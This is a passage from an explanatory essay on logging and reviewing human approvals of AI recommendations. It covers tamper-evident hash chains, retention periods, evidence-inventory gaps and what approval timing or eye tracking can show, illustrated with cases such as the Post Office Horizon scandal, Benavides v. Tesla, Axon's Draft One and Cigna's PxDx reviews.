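| Available but unopened | Damage estimate, second tab of three; analyst's comment, "yard use may have changed", third tab of three |
| Requests and refusals | 10:42:10, imagery of building 209 since February; 10:42:11, refused by the partner agency's archive with the message "account not cleared" |
| Times | 14 May; opened 10:42:06, approved 10:42:15; both from the headquarters clock |
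| Decision | Approved by X, who had signed in with a card and a code |
| Reason | "Vehicles match a store", dictated at 10:44, before the strike |

The image of the trucks has a capture date, a loading date and a date on its label because each provides different information. If the label had said 12 May, comparing it with the capture date would show that the display was misleading. The loading date shows how long the system had held the picture.

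The log should record the threshold, because a score of 0.87 means more to a reviewer who knows it. If headquarters had lowered the threshold from 0.90 the week before, it would share responsibility for putting the building in front of the officer. The log should also store the score as the screen presented it, because an officer who sees only a green tick has less reason to hesitate than one who sees 0.87 next to a threshold of 0.80.

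The unopened comment damages the officer's case more than any other entry. The log should record both its wording and what was visible before anyone opened it. A tab marked "Comments (1)" gives little warning, whereas one marked "Yard use may have changed" would have conveyed the doubt without a click.

The log should also record the exact text of the refusal. Many archives hide files that a user is not cleared to see, so a search may return "no results" even though the picture exists. An officer who reads "account not cleared" knows there may be something to find and can telephone someone who has access, while one who reads "no results" will probably stop looking. If the log records both messages as "request unsuccessful", a reviewer cannot tell which one the officer saw and loses much of the evidence about whether the officer should have waited.

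The reason has its own timestamp so that a reviewer can see whether it came before the bad news. Brandes's format for decision records similarly has separate fields for when the decision took effect and when somebody recorded it, with an automatic check on the gap between them. Here the gap is two minutes, which is short enough for the record to be useful, but the dictated reason gives little detail and doesn't mention the refused request.

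A thousand images, enough for about 166 records like this one, take up about 1 gigabyte at one megabyte each. Video takes more space: eight hours at 2 megabits per second comes to 7.2 gigabytes. At that rate, a hundred workstations recording around the clock would fill about 2.2 terabytes a day, and nearly 400 terabytes in six months.

A compromise is for each workstation to keep overwriting the last minute of video and save it only when a recommendation opens. For the approval at 10:42, the saved minute and the nine seconds would take about 17 megabytes. Event entries are smaller, at perhaps a few hundred bytes each. Redrawing also saves space, since many approvals can share one stored file, but engineers must keep old versions running.

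### Listing what the officer was not shown

The table still doesn't show whether the partner agency had a picture of the market. The folder behind "Account not cleared" might contain a picture of stalls, another picture of trucks, or nothing. Only an evidence inventory can show which, and the recommending system cannot produce one alone. It can list what its connected archives return, but its log will contain nothing from any other archive, not even a file name, date or error message.

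Decision provenance, a line of research that Brandes describes as the technical side of reviewability, has the same limit. It traces data as it moves through connected systems, so an investigator could follow the picture of the trucks from the camera to the officer's screen and find where somebody mislabelled it. Because the picture of the market never moved towards the officer, there would be no movement to trace.

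The system can record which sources it searched and which it could not. An entry such as "searched: headquarters archive and drone archive; refused: partner agency; offline since 09:15: satellite archive" would take no effort from the officer and would give the investigator a list of places to ask. If the screen had also displayed the entry, the officer would have known at 10:42 that the satellite archive was offline. The list would still omit any archive that the designers did not know about.

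People have to do the rest. The officer's own unit is a poor choice because it doesn't know what others hold and has an interest in the answer. An investigator with authority over several agencies would be better, or an intelligence headquarters that can ask them all. For Minab, a review of all relevant imagery would have done part of this work, but nobody had ordered one by July.

The wording of the investigator's request affects what agencies find. If the investigator asks for "evidence of a market", staff will search with hindsight and may produce a faint shape that no analyst would have noticed in time. It is fairer to ask each agency for everything from 2 February onward that it held on that yard at 10:42, including pictures that seem to support the strike. The officer's decision would look more reasonable given ten recent pictures of trucks and one of stalls than given the picture of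 stalls alone.

For each item, the agency should give the time of capture, the time the file reached its archive and the accounts that could open it. A drone might have photographed the market stalls at 09:30 and landed at 11:00 with the picture still on its memory card. If the officer approved the strike between those times, the picture existed but no one could have sent it. Agencies can supply these details reliably only if their archives keep arrival times and old access lists. Many systems store only the current permissions, so an administrator who updates them in June may erase the only proof of who could open the picture in May.

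## Who keeps the log, and what if it is altered or missing?

The body that controlled the evidence often also controls the log. A partner agency that refused the officer's request for imagery keeps the fullest record of the refusal in its own archive, and a headquarters that lowered the threshold for recommendations runs the server that stores the old figure. An administrator who overwrites old access lists may only be tidying up, but the overwriting also benefits the agency that held the picture of the market.

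An officer under investigation would struggle to get any of this, because they may lose access to the system on the first day, and keeping a private copy of a secret log would be a crime. The families of the dead may not know that a log exists. After Minab, the Pentagon has kept both the records and the report about them.

This matters even when nobody is dishonest. A records office short of disk space will delete old refusals on schedule without considering whether they might help someone.

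### Making alterations detectable

A *tamper-evident log* lets people detect when someone else has changed a record, though it doesn't prevent the change. Most designs use a *hash function*, H, to calculate each record's hash. For a good modern function, nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

In a *hash chain*, the system calculates each hash from the new record and the hash before it:

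h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

The third hash therefore depends on the third record and, through the second hash, on everything earlier.

In a simplified hash chain, each record has a number that stands for its text. Starting from 0, each new hash is calculated by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the record's number and keeping the last three digits. If somebody later changed the second record from "refused" to "newer imagery delivered", the officer would look careless.

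| Record | Its number | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42:10, newer imagery requested | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 10:42:11, refused | 538, changed to 617 | 422 | 501 |
| 10:42:15, approved | 291 | 245 | 798 |

Originally, 7 × 412 + 538 = 3422, which gives 422. After the change, 7 × 412 + 617 = 3501, which gives 501. The third record is untouched, but its hash changes too, from 245 to 798. A reviewer who recalculates the chain and compares it with the stored hashes finds the first mismatch at the refusal. (A forger could beat this toy by finding a false record whose number also ends in 538. Real hash functions are designed to make that infeasible.)

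An administrator with full control can still cheat by replacing the stored hashes as well, since the forged chain of 412, 501 and 798 is consistent. To prevent this, headquarters must send the latest hash to an outside body. If it sends 245 to an inspectorate at 10:43, any later version of the three records must also have 245 as its final hash. The inspectorate can hold that number without learning anything about the strike, provided the system adds a secret random value to each record so that nobody can guess the text by trial and error. But if headquarters sends a hash only at midnight, the administrator has more than thirteen hours to alter the morning's records.

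A *Merkle tree* lets someone check one record without seeing the others. The system hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. For four records with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root is H(H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*)). To prove that the third record belongs to the log, headquarters gives the court the record and two hashes, *d* and H(*a*, *b*). The court calculates *c* from the record, works up to the root and compares the result with the root that the inspectorate holds. With a million records, the proof needs about twenty hashes. A court could therefore verify the approval at 10:42 without seeing any other strike, which weakens one common argument for withholding everything.

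Anyone who controls a workstation can set its clock back. A *trusted timestamp* comes instead from an outside service, which receives the record's hash, adds the time and signs the two together. The signature proves that the record existed by that time. If the officer's dictated reason has a signed time of 10:44, nobody invented it after hearing about the market, although it could be a stock phrase that the officer dictates every time.

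These methods show whether a record has changed since it entered the log, but not whether it was true or complete when the system wrote it. If the workstation converted "account not cleared" into "no results" before logging the message, the chain will show only that the wrong words haven't changed since. If the software never logged the request, the chain will run from the opening to the approval without a visible gap. The reviewer in the example would know that somebody had changed the second record, but nobody could recover "refused" from 422. The original can be restored only if the outside body holds a full copy, encrypted if necessary.

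### Sealed records at the Post Office

In the British Post Office scandal, many records were wrong before anyone sealed them. Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu ran for the Post Office, often showed that a branch should have had more cash than it did. Sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran the branches, had to make up the difference. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted about 700 people, many of them largely on Horizon's figures.

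Fujitsu kept an archive of branch transactions with digital seals to detect alterations, and its employees described these checks in witness statements for prosecutions. Even if the seals worked as intended, they couldn't reveal a bug that had corrupted an account before the data reached the archive. They also didn't protect against Fujitsu's own staff, who could insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely, in some cases so that the sub-postmaster appeared to have made them. The Post Office denied for years that such remote access was possible.

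Sub-postmasters had no way to test the figures. They could print a limited set of reports in the branch, but Fujitsu held the fuller audit data. The Post Office could request that data, but had to pay extra above an annual quota and often didn't ask. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. One of the most useful documents was Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office resisted disclosing when sub-postmasters sued.

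In December 2019 the High Court found that the early version of Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, was "not remotely robust". In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, finding that the Post Office had treated a shortfall on the system as a proven loss and left the accused to prove otherwise. An approver could easily have to disprove a log in the same way. To challenge an entry that reads "newer imagery delivered", an officer would need the software's fault reports and a list of everyone who could write to the log, and the organisation making the accusation would hold both.

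### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo survived with serious injuries.

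McGee was not an approver, since Autopilot does not ask for consent before it acts, but the argument about blame was similar. Tesla said an inattentive driver had caused the crash, and the plaintiffs said the car's design had contributed to it. What the car had detected was relevant to both positions, and Tesla was the obvious source of that information. A year earlier, Fortune (2018) had reported that even federal crash investigators depended on the company, because its cars stored data in a format nobody else could read.

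After a fatal crash, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have the key data. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, describe how the plaintiffs got it anyway. They had recovered a chip from the car and enlisted a hacker known as greentheonly. According to the account quoted by FlowingData (2025), he found the data within minutes in a copy of the chip's contents, where it was marked for deletion. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers. ITC.ua reports that Tesla's lawyer admitted the company had been "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything on purpose.

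The plaintiffs used the data to reconstruct on video what the car had detected before the crash, including pedestrians at specific distances. This made it harder to attribute the crash only to where McGee was looking. In August 2025 the jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to him and one-third to Tesla, according to Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

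Jurors don't give reasons, so we can't tell how much of Tesla's third was due to the recovered data. The plaintiffs had other arguments. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) highlights Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and its weak checks on drivers' attention. In discussing the punitive damages, it also mentions suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data.

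Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that the court should not have admitted the evidence about Tesla's data because it prejudiced the jury. The complaint about prejudice deserves some sympathy, since jurors who are angry about a lost file may let that anger lead them to blame a company for the crash itself. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Ifeng Tech (2026), a Chinese news site, reported that the case was on appeal in July and that three state attorneys general had asked the appeals court to overturn the award or at least reduce the punitive damages.

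The plaintiffs could prove the data existed because they had the car's own copy. An approver's workstation belongs to the employer, and technicians may wipe it and issue it to someone else within weeks.

### Draft One and the missing first draft

Sometimes a record is missing because the designers decided not to create it. Draft One, from the American police supplier Axon, uses AI to draft a report from the audio of an officer's body camera. The officer is supposed to correct the draft and then sign off on it. The finished report is often the main written account of an arrest or a use of force.

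EFF, a digital rights group, found in July 2025 that the software's draft of a police report vanished when the officer closed the window. If the final report included a threatening gesture by a suspect, nobody could later establish whether the officer had added it or the software had inferred it from the audio. An Axon product manager had explained that the company didn't store drafts "by design", to spare its customers "disclosure headaches".

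The audit log recorded little about the use of Draft One, Axon's tool for drafting police reports, beyond the fact that an officer had requested a draft and signed an acknowledgement. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't list the reports written with it. Police in Frederick, Colorado, couldn't either until Axon exported a list from its internal tracking, so the supplier had a better record of what the officers were doing than their chief did.

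Axon defended the deletion of drafts in a statement included in *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. It argued that police had always kept only the final, approved report, and that an unalterable audit trail recorded each use of Draft One. The comparison with older practice is weak, because an officer who rewrites their own sentences wrote both versions. As EFF points out, a Draft One report has two authors, the officer and the AI, and the deleted draft was the only evidence of which one wrote what.

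California responded with SB 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. It took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 524* requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report, and to keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it drew on. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, so a lawyer cannot treat the software's mistakes as the officer's testimony. A Utah law from the same year is narrower. According to EFF's summary, it requires a disclaimer and the officer's certification that the report is accurate.

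A saved draft makes it easy to compare what the software proposed with what the person accepted. If "threatening gesture" appears in both the draft and the accepted version, the software introduced it and the officer kept it. The comparison can't show whether the officer checked the footage first.

EFF observed that Draft One as then built could not comply with the law. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* announced a feature for December 2025 that stores the original draft, but an administrator has to turn it on, and the officer's later edits are still not recorded. The stored draft can also differ from what the officer saw. Police forces can have the software insert obvious errors to check that officers are reading the drafts, but it adds these after generating the draft and leaves them out of the saved copy. An administrator can also have drafts deleted along with the footage they came from,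 though the guide warns against this if the force has to keep its reports for longer.

Police forces can block Draft One for certain types of incident. The same audit trail records the incident type with each request, so it can also give a supervisor very good evidence that an officer was blocked, changed the type and tried again.

Axon (2025) describes a process that compares the draft with the report and stores an assessment of the changes. A later scheme, in Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case*, would use such pairs to learn each force's preferred style and delete them within six hours. The company could therefore study how officers edited their drafts while a defendant could not obtain the draft in their own case.

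### What a court may infer

When a log is missing, a court doesn't know whether somebody destroyed it, a disk failed or the law never required one. The European Court of Human Rights faced the last possibility in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Nikolay Glukhin had held a one-man protest on the Moscow underground in August 2019. Police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel, identified him in less than two days and arrested him in the underground several days later. He believed that they had used face recognition to identify him and again to locate him for the arrest, but he couldn't prove it. As far as the Court could tell, Russian law did not require the police to record such searches or to show him any record they had made.

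The Court accepted that the police had used face recognition. The pictures contained nothing that identified him, and the government offered no other explanation for how quickly he was identified. The government also did not answer a direct question about the technology, and defended the arrest by citing the decree that had put face-recognition cameras in the underground. The Court took into account how hard it was to prove anything without an official record. It found violations of his rights to privacy and free expression and awarded him €9,800 in damages.

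This inference established only that the police had used the software. A fast arrest does not show what the similarity score was, or whether an officer saw a second face that matched almost as well. The Court held that states using face recognition need detailed rules and strong safeguards. It listed procedures for preserving the integrity of personal data and for destroying it among the general safeguards for such data, but it did not require a log of every search.

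The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), turns some inferences from missing evidence into legal presumptions. It covers products, including software, that first go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A claimant with a plausible case can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. A recital in the copy on the legal database Lexaris extends this presumption to products that lack a legally required means of logging. Even after full disclosure, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its role in the harm, is likely. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

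The directive would help the man the constable picked out much less than it seems. It compensates for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, so a night in a cell would not qualify by itself. The defendant would normally be the software's supplier, which has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal. If the police hold the log and the supplier has no copy, the man must use some other law to get it. The presumption about logging applies only if another law requires logging, and the AI Act will not require it for police face matchers before December 2027. Even if he succeeds, the presumption concerns the product and does not settle whether the constable was careless with it.

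A supplier that deleted the file before anyone sued might also argue that it has nothing to disclose. General rules on destroyed evidence would then matter. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

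American federal courts are more cautious with electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost data was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it. If the loss was careless and harms the other side, the judge may order only what is needed to repair the harm. The rule applies only to data the party should already have been preserving for a lawsuit, so it usually doesn't cover routine deletion before anyone complains. Criminal defendants have even less protection. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police who fail to preserve potentially useful evidence violate the federal right to due process only if they acted in bad faith.

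At the extreme, a court can decide the whole case against a party that destroyed or withheld evidence. A family in another Florida lawsuit asked for this in August 2026, claiming that Tesla had repeatedly refused to hand over impact test records, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*.

These rules mostly assume two sides, one of which lost the evidence. A mistaken strike can involve three: the victims, the military and the officer. Suppose headquarters loses the log entry for 10:42. If it recorded the refused request, it would have embarrassed headquarters and helped the officer. A reviewer who infers that the entry "must have looked bad" and disciplines the officer has punished someone who never controlled the log. When victims sue the state, a court can fairly draw the inference against the state as a whole. In proceedings against the officer,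 the reviewer should draw it only against headquarters, if at all.

Under that approach, a unit can protect a careless colleague by losing the log. The unit therefore has to face a consequence for the loss, such as an automatic finding that it failed to keep proper records.

### Who may read the log

Secrecy is the usual reason for refusing access, and courts often accept it on trust. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it, though no judge had read it. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained little that looked like a military secret. The families went back to court, but the judges refused to reopen the case because the Air Force could reasonably have feared that the report would reveal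 how the aircraft worked.

Victims can benefit from a secret log without reading it. In some British civil cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate examines secret evidence on behalf of a party who may not see it. The advocate could tell the judge that an archive had refused the officer's request. But special advocates generally can't discuss the secret material with the people they represent, so the advocate could not ask anybody in the market whether the stalls had been there all week.

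Refusing the approving officer access to the record is harder to justify, because the officer has already seen the screen. As a simple protection, the workstation could issue a receipt at the moment of approval with the record's number, its hash and a signed time. None of these reveals anything about the strike, so the officer could keep the receipt at home. If headquarters later denied that the record existed, or produced a different one, the officer could use the receipt as evidence against that claim or substitute. Someone with clearance would still have to open the record itself.

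Inspectors need access to the logs before anything goes wrong, and they should choose the samples themselves. An inspector who first sees a system's logs after a disaster can't tell whether a forty-second gap is suspicious or routine.

### How long to keep it

The AI Act's six-month minimum would be enough for an internal inquiry that begins promptly. The military inquiries into the *Vincennes* and Uruzgan both finished well within that time. People outside the military waited much longer for an answer.

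| Case | Events | First major judgment or verdict | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glukhin | August 2019 | July 2023 | Almost four years |
| Benavides | April 2019 | August 2025 | More than six years |
| Post Office | Prosecutions from 1999 | 2019 | Up to twenty years |

The law on defective products allows for some of this delay. Under the new directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market, or twenty-five if the injury is slow to appear. A log kept for six months could be gone before the three-year period begins.

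The normal retention period only has to last until somebody demands that the organisation preserve the log, not until the verdict. People can do this within weeks if they know that software was involved. Someone arrested after a face search may not find out until trial, if ever, and a family in another country is even less likely to find out. It would make sense to start the retention period when the organisation tells the affected person that it used a recommending system, so that an organisation that tells nobody can't delete the log.

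Still images take up little space, so privacy is a better argument for deleting them than the cost of storage. A log of police face searches contains many pictures of people who resembled a suspect and did nothing wrong. The police could delete these pictures fairly soon after a search that led nowhere. After an arrest, though, the person arrested needs the police to keep the runner-up's face and score, which may be the best evidence that the constable had a reason to hesitate.

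Every deletion should leave a record of who deleted what, when and under which rule. With a Merkle tree, the system can erase a record and keep its hash, which is enough to check that the rest of the log is intact. A reviewer could then tell whether a record was deleted on schedule or somebody removed it after the strike.

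## Can timing and clicks tell inattention from lack of evidence?

If the log from 10:42 survives and a reviewer is allowed to read it, the reviewer will probably find times and clicks, because almost any software can record them easily. They show that the officer approved the strike nine seconds after opening the recommendation and did not open the newer picture. An officer who has only an old picture and a score to look at will also finish quickly, so the nine seconds do not prove carelessness, even though they look bad.

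### The 1.2-second reviews at Cigna

The best-documented dispute over approval times concerns health insurance rather than the use of force. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the code for the treatment with the code for the diagnosis. If the pair was not on a list called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the denial. One former Cigna doctor described clicking through fifty denials at a time in about ten seconds.

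The figures came from internal records, including a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each doctor had handled. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Spending even a minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, so she can't have read all the patient files. Speed is strong evidence when the time is too short for the required work.

But accounts differ on what the doctors reviewed. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. If fifty claims for the same blood test all carry the same diagnosis, and the policy does not list it, a doctor needs to check the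 policy only once. An average of about a second per claim might then be enough to look at everything on the screen. That would be a fair defence of the doctor, but it would do little to excuse the company for designing a medical review without the medical file.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 vitamin D test that confirmed a deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer later found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor relied on his records and still made the wrong decision, so a longer first review might not have changed the result.

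Cigna replied publicly that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it pays 94 per cent of the claims automatically, and that no patient loses care, because the review comes after treatment. In its answer to the lawsuit that followed, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It also said that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and would not support the patients' legal claims even if it were right.

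No court has decided who is correct. At the end of March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the claim that Cigna had improperly denied benefits but allowed the patients to amend it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The patients chose not to amend it, but the judge let some of them proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in its members' interests and had broken California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News notes that a ruling at that stage concerns only whether the claims are plausible. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the trial was set for 30 November 2027. Those documents may show how the 1.2-second figure was calculated. An average over batches, for instance,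 would not show whether a doctor paused over one unusual claim.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who said he had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, software that identified suspected militants in Gaza. Other sources said the main check was that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts had to verify targets independently. If the sources are right, the content of the check is more damaging than its length, because spending longer confirming that a target is a man would not show whether he is a militant.

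### How well logs measure attention

Researchers have tested timing logs most thoroughly in hospitals. Certified American patient-record systems must log who views, edits or prints any part of a record. The *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* explains that lawyers in malpractice cases use these logs to find out, for example, whether a doctor opened an important note right after a colleague wrote it or hours later.

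The logs are less reliable for measuring how long somebody spent reading. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies that used such logs. Only eight reported checking their measures against another source, and only one of those compared logged time with screen recordings. Another study cited a supplier's comparison with direct observation of 337 clinicians, but the supplier had not published the results.

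In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, observers followed 101 patient visits and compared their notes with the log. For steps such as logging in, the times agreed closely on average. But for physicians' logins, the spread in the difference between visits was more than seven times the average difference. Such errors tend to cancel out over a hundred visits, but a reviewer usually has only one approval to judge. The comparison also didn't test whether anybody was paying attention after logging in.

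The main difficulty is that logs don't show what a user does between clicks. If two minutes pass, the user may have been reading carefully or fetching a coffee, and researchers have to choose a rule for such gaps. The *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*, which covered 200,081 American physicians, used a supplier's measure that treats a user as inactive after five seconds without mouse or keyboard activity. *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors* counted gaps of up to five minutes as work. An officer who studied a picture for two minutes without touching the mouse or keyboard would get a few seconds of credit under the first rule and the full two minutes under the second. Under either rule, an officer who left the room for those two minutes would get the same credit as the one who studied the picture.

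In seventeen of the studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed, researchers warned that logs may undercount the time people spend using the system, for example when they read without clicking. Anyone given a figure for "active review time" should ask for the raw event times and the rule used to calculate it. For the 10:42 review, a five-second cut-off could reduce the recorded time from nine seconds to five.

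### Looking without seeing

Eye tracking records where a person looked, but this does not fully solve the problem, because people can look at something without noticing it. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe showed this in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013). They asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, although the eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

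The 12 radiologists did not notice the gorilla, although a stored image and the gaze record would prove that it was on the screen and that their eyes rested on it. A reviewer with both records would have excellent evidence for the false conclusion that they had noticed it.

Unlike an officer approving a strike, who has every reason to look for civilians, the radiologists had no reason to look for a gorilla. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, also warn that many medical studies of this effect do not establish why people missed something. An experiment they cite is closer to the approving officer's situation because the object people missed was highly relevant to their task. In a simulated traffic stop, about 58 per cent of police trainees and 33 per cent of experienced officers failed to notice a gun in plain view on the dashboard.

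Experience helped there, but it can also make people miss things. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid an image of a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss the large version. They interpret this as a sign of expertise, because the analysts had learned to filter out whatever didn't help them match prints. A targeting officer trained to recognise military vehicles might filter out market stalls in the same way. Whether that excuses the officer depends partly on whether anyone had made looking for civilians part of the job.

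Recent experiments with AI advice suggest that gaze still carries some information. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), people judged chest X-rays with the help of AI recommendations, and they looked at the X-ray for longer when the recommendation was wrong. In those cases, they looked for an average of 4.26 seconds if the AI gave no explanation and 5.12 seconds if it gave one they could check against the image. So people seem to slow down when something doesn't fit, and a better display gives them more reason to. But the 0.86-second gap is a difference between averages, so it would not help much to classify a single approval. It also shows that changing the interface can change the record left by people doing the same task.

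The link between viewing time and accuracy doesn't always run in the same direction either. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* describes one study in which people who looked longer at the abnormal parts of a heart tracing were more accurate, and another in which shorter readings went with higher accuracy. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small 2026 pilot, found that computer-aided detection changed how long radiologists spent on chest images and how much of the lungs they looked at. It also suggests that responses to AI prompts vary between types of imaging. Probably no number of seconds separates careful approvers from careless ones. Comparing the officer's review with the same officer's earlier reviews of similar material on the same screen would be fairer than applying a general threshold.

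Records of opened items have the same weakness as gaze records, because a person can open a file without reading it. The most useful trace is often a follow-up action that makes sense only if the person understood the item, such as opening the newer picture and then phoning the unit that took it.

### Approval rates, refusals and reasons

A unit that approves 98 per cent of recommendations may be rubber-stamping them, or it may have a very good recommending system. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A careful officer catches 15 of these and mistakenly refuses 5 sound ones, and so approves 980. A careless officer who wants to look independent refuses 20 at random, and so also approves 980, but catches on average fewer than one of the errors. Because their approval rates are identical, a reviewer can tell the officers apart only by finding out which recommendations were wrong.

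An approval rate of exactly 100 per cent over thousands of cases is more suspicious, but its meaning still depends on which cases are counted. Cigna's 94 per cent is the share of claims that the software paid without asking a doctor. A reviewer would want to know how often doctors disagreed with the software about the rest, which that figure does not measure.

Refusals are decent evidence that an officer was able to say no, but weaker evidence that the officer read carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on a task with AI advice. In both groups, people rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. An officer who distrusts the software may therefore refuse many recommendations without checking any of them. In the harder rounds, the experimenters completely obscured one feature of the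 image, so nobody could check the advice by eye. A count of errors alone would not reveal that people who followed wrong advice in those rounds lacked the evidence to correct it.

The effort needed to refuse also affects the approval rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If approval takes one click and refusal opens a form with twelve fields, a high approval rate may reflect the form. The log should therefore record how much effort each choice required.

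A written reason is most useful when it contains something the officer could have learned only from the evidence. "Vehicles match a store" could come from the headline of the recommendation. "Stalls in the May picture look derelict, and the patrol report says the market closed in April" shows that the officer had seen the newer picture and thought about it, even if the conclusion was wrong. A note like that would rule out the possibility that the officer was denied the evidence, and make carelessness much less likely. A stock phrase doesn't prove that the officer didn't see the evidence or didn't think about it, since careful people also write generic notes. And if a chatbot drafted the reason, the detail may show only that the chatbot had access to the file.

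Software could also prompt the officer for their own judgement before showing the score. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a measure of this kind, which counts the cases where someone abandons a correct initial judgement for the system's wrong one. If the officer had typed "looks like a market" and then approved the strike after seeing 0.87, the reviewer would know that the evidence was available and the officer had taken it in. The extra step would take time, possibly too much for a ninety-second decision.

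### How much nine seconds proves

A reviewer usually learns more from what evidence was available than from how long the officer took, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the only two explanations are that the officer was careless or that the officer had nothing contrary to read. Before looking at the log, the reviewer puts the chance of carelessness at 0.3.

The log shows a nine-second review. Suppose a careless officer would be that quick with probability 0.8, and an officer with nothing contrary to read with probability 0.6. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

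(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 0.36

The chance of carelessness has risen only from 0.30 to 0.36, because quick reviews are common under both explanations.

Now suppose that the reviewer ignores the time and learns instead, from an evidence inventory, that a contrary picture was available and the officer never opened it. The probability of this finding is 0.7 if the officer was careless. If there was really nothing to read, the finding must be a mistake, perhaps because the archive granted the officer access only after the strike and recorded the wrong date. Let the probability of such a mistake be 0.02. Then:

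(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.21 / 0.224 ≈ 0.94

Adding the nine seconds to this finding would raise the result only to about 0.95, even if the two pieces of evidence were independent.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions, as changing one number at a time shows.

| Assumption changed | After the nine-second review | After the unopened picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.94 |
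| Prior chance of carelessness is 0.1, not 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Officers with nothing to read are this quick with probability 0.1, not 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| The inventory is wrong with probability 0.2, not 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

If officers in the unit normally take a minute even over an empty folder, a fast approval is good evidence of inattention. An unopened picture is only mediocre evidence of it when the inventory of what the officer could open is unreliable, which is likely when archives don't keep old access lists.

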